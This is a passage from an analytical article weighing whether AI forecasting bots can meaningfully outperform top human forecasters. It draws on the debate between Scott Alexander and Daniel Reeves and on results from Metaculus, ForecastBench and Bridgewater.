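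A bot could therefore exceed a limit that holds for people who read only the news, and Preseen designed its system to look for such records. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people with automated tools can find the same records, but it is hard to decide which tools count as simple. If the humans may consult a forecasting bot, they can match it by copying its answer, so the prediction could hardly fail. The Cup cannot settle this because its human entrants may use AI.

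More information also improves forecasts only up to a point. Gardner argues that AI may somewhat extend the one or two years over which superforecasters reliably beat a coin toss, but that the world's complexity will always limit how far ahead it can forecast. Alexander thinks the limit varies by question. He suggests that a genius who fully understood AI and economics could almost know whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. This seems too optimistic, since the answer also depends on laws and political choices that nobody has made yet.

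### How much room is left

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects bots to become only slightly better than the best people over the next couple of years. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in July 2026, he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. In the 2010 study, markets predicted film revenues, American football and baseball only a little better than opinion polls or very simple statistical models did.

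Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the gains in Reeves's study look small partly because of what they are compared with. For football, adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was at home improved its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Switching from the improved model to a prediction market added another 0.4 points, half as much as knowing how good the teams were.

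He also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the market's error was still only about 4% smaller than the simple model's. Alexander's comparison with geopolitics is more persuasive. On Metaculus, skilled humans beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for markets in the sports data, so a limit estimated from sport would have been lower than what people already achieve.

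Alexander puts the chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than top humans at about 70%. He estimates how much better using three analogies and a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, Pro forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column shows the average probability that such an AI would give to events that later happen, when a market run by top humans has them at 50%.

| If AI's lead over top humans matched | Highest score | Average forecast |
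|---|---|---|
| Markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| The lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs' lead over top players | 85 | 62% |

The rise from 50% to 54% is an average, and the differences on individual questions are larger. A calibrated bot could reach 54% by giving half of these events 64% and the other half 36%, which would put it about 4 Cup points per question ahead of the market. An average of 62% corresponds to forecasts of about 74% and 26%, and a lead of 12 points. If scores varied as much as they did between the bot and Pro teams in spring, even the 4-point lead would be statistically significant after about 80 questions. Many questions offer less room for improvement because the answer is already nearly certain.

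The analogies are weak evidence about where the limit on forecasting skill is, because forecasters often lack the facts that matter most, whereas chess players can see the whole board. Alexander also says that his conversions rely on rough arithmetic, some of it done with AI, and that Samotsvety's published record is partly an advertisement.

### Alexander's test

Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but wrote in July 2026 that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He proposed watching whether bots keep improving after they match top human forecasters. If they level off there, people may be close to the limit in forecasting, and perhaps in persuasion and research too. If they keep improving, he thinks AI could also surpass people at other skills. He expected a good indication by July 2027 and a decisive answer by July 2028.

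Reeves objects that a plateau in forecasting would be weak evidence about other skills. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so no AI could play it better than a child. He expects AI to become far better than people at most other things. His objection is sound if bots plateau, since the cause could be that events are unpredictable. It has less force if bots keep improving, because that would directly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

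A plateau could also have causes unrelated to a ceiling, such as a shortage of good training questions or slower improvement in language models. To show that people were near the limit, researchers would also need evidence that better information and new methods no longer improved forecasts.

### Results since the prediction

According to Wilson, the bot team has closed almost all of its gap with the Pros since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay. Most of the bots' shortfall in 2025 was therefore avoidable. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that bots would not meaningfully outperform skilled people, and a tie is consistent with that.

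The latest results cannot show whether progress has stopped. General-purpose models have been gaining about 0.9 points a month, which would be about 3.6 points over the four months between seasons. The bot team gained 1 point from spring to summer, with a standard error of about 3.6, so the result is consistent with both a plateau and the earlier trend.

ForecastBench also doesn't settle whether forecasting skill has a ceiling. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found no entry that beat the market price. A ceiling near the market's accuracy could explain this, but small advantages would also be hard to detect in the sample.

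Bridgewater's researchers provide more direct evidence that some error is avoidable, because a blend of their AI's forecasts and market prices was more accurate than the prices alone. If the prices had already reflected the best use of all available information, no blend could have been more accurate. The gain was less than 5%, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor never say how large an advantage would be meaningful.

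The Cup win does not contradict them either. They expected teams to be the hardest opponents, but the Cup ranks people individually, rewards constant updating, and mixes geopolitics with other subjects. The FutureEval comparison is closer to what they had in mind because the Pros can exchange arguments, and the bots have not outperformed the Pros there.

If the trend that Alexander used in July continues, the best bots will score about 42 on Metaculus's scale by July 2027, compared with 36 for the Pros. That 6-point lead would be clear in a season as precise as spring 2026, but fall just short of statistical significance in one as noisy as the summer.
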